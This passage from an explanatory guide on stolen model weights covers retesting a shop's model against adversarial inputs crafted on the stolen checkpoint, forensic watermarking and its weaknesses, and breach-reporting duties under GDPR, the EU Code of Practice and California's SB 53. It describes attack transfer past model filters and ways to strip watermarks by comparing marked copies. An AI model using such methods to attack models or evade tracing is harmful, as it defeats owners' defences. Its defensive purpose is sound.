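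Nobody can recall copied weights, data or methods. A court can order a known person to hand over his devices, as in the case against Xuechen Li, but the owner can't be sure that no other copy exists. A customer can change a password exposed in a stolen email, but not her medical history. If the thief took an encrypted file without its key, re-encrypting the owner's copy with a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy, because the old key still opens it. The owner has to destroy the old key or keep it secret permanently.

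Even when the shop treats an artifact as public, it should go on protecting its own copies, because most attackers don't have the thief's.

### Retesting the product

Tests that gave attackers only a customer's access no longer reflect the risk. The defender repeats the earlier two-team test and gives one team checkpoint 18, the file the thief has. The current release comes from a later point in the same training run, so inputs crafted on the checkpoint may well work on the release too.

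She then tries the successful inputs on related models, such as those the shop fine-tuned from the same weights. For comparison, she also tries inputs crafted on an unrelated public model. Suppose the shop has a second model, which was not stolen, that answers questions about returns. If 60 of 200 inputs from the stolen checkpoint fool it, compared with 20 of 200 from the public model, the theft has raised the success rate against it from 10 to 30 per cent.

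The model's owner can respond by retraining the model or by changing the filters around it. Retraining produces new weights, but Mądry and colleagues' test with a separately trained copy suggests that a model trained on the same data in the same way may keep many of the old weaknesses. New filters are quicker to install, and the thief can't test attacks against them on the stolen copy.

In the earlier example, 90 per cent of attack emails fooled the model and 20 per cent of those passed the filters, so 18 per cent succeeded. Invented figures for each response show how to compare them:

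- Retraining lowers the first rate to 60 per cent, and 12 per cent of attacks succeed.
- New filters lower the second rate to 5 per cent, and 4.5 per cent succeed.
- Both together leave 3 per cent.

A training run costs the shop about $100 in computing, so it can afford both to retrain the model and to use the filters. A developer whose model cost tens of millions of dollars to train would normally start with the filters, but would still have to retrain if the integrity check showed that someone had tampered with the model.

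Neither measure changes the stolen copy or what it has memorised. The defender should therefore run the extraction audit on checkpoint 18 itself, which may also contain text from emails that the shop has since deleted.

### Forensic watermarks

The owner can recognise a suspected copy of a model on a public website by its hash only if nobody has altered the file. A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that can survive some changes. If the owner gives each copy a different pattern, they can tell which copy leaked.

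The method that Brown and colleagues tested in January 2026 starts with a 128-bit message that records a time and an origin, such as a data centre or server. An error-correcting code adds check bits so that a reader can recover the message even if a few bits are wrong. The program picks R weights at random from one layer and gives each bit its own secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each chosen weight. It then adds the pattern, scaled by a factor γ, to those weights if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0.

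To read bit k, the owner multiplies each chosen weight wⱼ by its entry sₖⱼ in the pattern and adds up the results:

Σⱼ wⱼ · sₖⱼ ≈ ±γR + noise.

The sign gives the bit. The noise comes mainly from the original weights, and its typical size is σ√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Brown and colleagues set γ = 6σ/√R, which makes the signal 6σ√R, or six times the noise. If R is much larger than the number of bits, the owner would misread an unaltered bit only about once in a billion reads. They also make the watermark perpendicular to a gradient of the loss so that it has little effect on the model's predictions.

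Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and the program recovered the whole message. The code had 64 check bits, which can reliably correct only about seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4 per cent, so the actual error rate was probably well below 3 per cent.

The test covered one layer and did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. It was also mild compared with what a thief might do. In the same work, restoring a heavily compressed model took up to a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as the test used.

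The owner can read the mark only with access to the suspect's weights, so it doesn't help if the thief keeps the model private or offers it only through an interface. A thief with two differently marked copies of the same release can subtract one from the other to find the marked weights. The secret patterns need the same protection as a signing key, because someone who has them can remove the mark. Each marked copy also needs its own entry in the hash list.

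A watermark identifies a copy of a model, but it doesn't show who took it or stop anyone from running it. If ten people could read that copy, any of them may have taken it, and whoever published it may have got it from someone else. A mark in checkpoint 18 would help the shop recognise the file, but not work out who had used the token.

### When stolen weights are a breach of personal data

The prompt log contains customers' names and messages, which are personal data, so unauthorised access to it is a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR as adopted in 2016, a company must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Commission proposed a longer deadline in November 2025, so the shop should check the current text.

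The loss of checkpoint 18 is also a personal data breach if its weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that authorities should judge individually whether each model is anonymous.

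A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of it outputting personal data in response to queries are both insignificant for every person in the training data. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost, the time they take and any other information an attacker may have.

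The assessment also has to cover direct access to the weights and unintended disclosure of the model. According to the EDPB, an authority may reach different conclusions about an internal model and a public one. If the shop called its model anonymous because only two administrators could open the file, it has to reassess the model after the theft.

The planted-email audit might not settle the matter. In its best result, fewer than 0.3 per cent of invented details exceeded the threshold, which still allows up to 600 exposed details for 200,000 emails. The Opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Under it, developers should document their case for anonymity, which is easier before a theft than during the 72 hours after one.

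The Opinion deals with anonymity and lawful training, so applying it to a theft is an inference. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that authorities don't always agree on the general principles of anonymisation, so they may also reach different conclusions. Under the Opinion, they should use the most recent guidelines. In 2024 those dated from 2014, and newer ones could change the test. Without good evidence of anonymity, the shop would be prudent to treat the theft of the checkpoint as a breach. The people affected would then also include those whose emails are in the training data but no longer in the prompt log.

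California's breach law covers the unauthorised acquisition of computerised personal information, as LexBlog's *California Amends Breach Notification Statute* (2025) explains. A company that notifies more than 500 California residents of a breach must tell the Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*.

### Reporting the theft of weights

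Separate rules cover the theft of weights from developers of the largest models, even if the weights contain no personal data. The EU's Code of Practice (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) and California's SB 53 (available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) differ most in what triggers a report.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
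|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Which thefts count | A serious cybersecurity breach, including unauthorised access to weights or their transfer out of secure storage | Unauthorised access, modification or copying that "results in death or bodily injury" |
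| First report | Within five days of becoming aware | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional amendments |
| Legal force | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the AI Act | Binding |

Suppose a developer covered by both the Code and SB 53 discovers on 2 November that an outsider has copied its weights, and nobody has been harmed. The Code requires a first report by 7 November, but SB 53 doesn't require one. If the developer discovers on 1 December that the theft has led to someone's injury, SB 53 gives it until 16 December to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 has a separate reporting trigger for catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack by the model that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

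The Code also applies when a developer has only a reasonable suspicion, which matters because a theft often can't be proven from logs. But its wording is loose. The five days start when the developer learns of its model's "involvement" in the incident, a term that fits poorly when the model itself was stolen. The Code also defines exfiltration as the act of an "unauthorised actor", which may or may not include an engineer who was allowed to open the file but not to remove it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* likewise notes that the Code leaves questions open about when to report a serious incident.

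Neither set of rules covers the shop, whose model took roughly 10¹⁸ operations to train, about a hundred-millionth of California's threshold. The shop's only remaining duties are under data-protection law.

SB 53's main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Developers and the public can submit reports confidentially through a state website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training and stronger cybersecurity, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading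 AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals don't yet change what a developer must report.
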